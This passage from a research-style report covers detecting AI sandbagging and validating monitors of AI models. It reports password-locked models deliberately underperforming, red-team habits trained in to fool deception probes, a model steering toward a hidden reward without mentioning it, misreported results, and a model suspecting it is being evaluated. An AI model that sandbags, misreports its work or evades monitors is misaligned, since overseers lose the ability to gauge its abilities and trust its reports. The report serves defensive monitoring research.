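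Taylor and colleagues tried noise only after the contest, when they knew the answers. The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 (standard deviation 0.116) on tasks where Cedar and Oak were sandbagging and 1.038 (standard deviation 0.076) on tasks where they performed well. If both groups are normally distributed, a sandbagged task would have a higher ratio than a non-sandbagged one about 66 percent of the time (an AUROC of 0.66). Models that had only been told to underperform typically had ratios of about 2.

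It is unclear why noise worked so much less well here. Tice and colleagues had also tested two models with passwords and found ratios of 3.1 and 5.0, so the password alone does not explain the difference. Cedar had learned to imitate the output probabilities of a weaker model. That may be harder to disrupt than an instruction to answer incorrectly.

In the same contest, deception probes gave clearly higher scores for Cedar across many tests, at both a middle layer and the last one, but the blue team did not trust the scores enough to act on them. The probes failed on Oak, whose scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when the password was present. The red team had trained Oak and an honest model to overuse double negatives and repeat answer options, and both habits raised the probes' scores.

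The most effective method was to train each model on one correct solution from the test. This restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It also raised some honest models' scores by 10 percentage points, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it.

None of these disturbances would work as a live monitor for the misreporting assistant, because they require many runs of an altered copy and reveal a problem only when someone can score the answers. A company could use them before deployment, on experiments whose true results it knows, to see whether altered copies report those results more accurately than the original does.

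### Validating a monitor

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. To understand them better, researchers need test models whose hidden objective they know. A password that stops a model from sandbagging is useful because the same weights then produce both sandbagging and normal performance. In the sandbagging contest, each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test, which proved that it had the ability. If a monitor's score falls when the password is present, the monitor is responding to something connected with the sandbagging, not just to a peculiarity of that model.

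Even when a model's objective is known, researchers should change its internal state to confirm that what the monitor detects contributes to the behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in a small case. A user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the autoencoder's descriptions to have even numbers earn a penalty instead, and turned the edit into a steering vector. Adding this vector at a single token of the prompt produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did, so the descriptions had captured something that affected the choice.

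For the misreporting assistant, a good validation would combine several kinds of cases:

- false reports whose cause researchers have confirmed by swapping states between honest and dishonest runs
- false reports that the logit lens and a text monitor both miss, with a separate recall figure for this group
- honest reports from models with unusual habits, and a large sample of ordinary work, to measure false alarms
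- models and kinds of misreporting that played no part in training the monitor

Reporting recall separately for hidden cases keeps readable cases from masking the misses, but it requires enough hidden cases. A monitor that catches only 90 percent of them would still catch 30 out of 30 about 4 percent of the time. Thirty transcripts from one model may also all depend on the same mechanism, and would then provide little more evidence than one example. Taylor and colleagues had ten models, including those from a practice round, and say this is too few for statistical guarantees.

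Even a well-designed test may not represent ordinary use. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A monitor validated on such runs may have learned to recognize the activations of a model that suspects a test. Test cases should be as close to ordinary work as possible, and researchers should check whether the monitor still works when they suppress the model's suspicion. Training a model against a monitor can also make the monitor's readings unreliable, so developers should keep some validation cases and monitors out of training.
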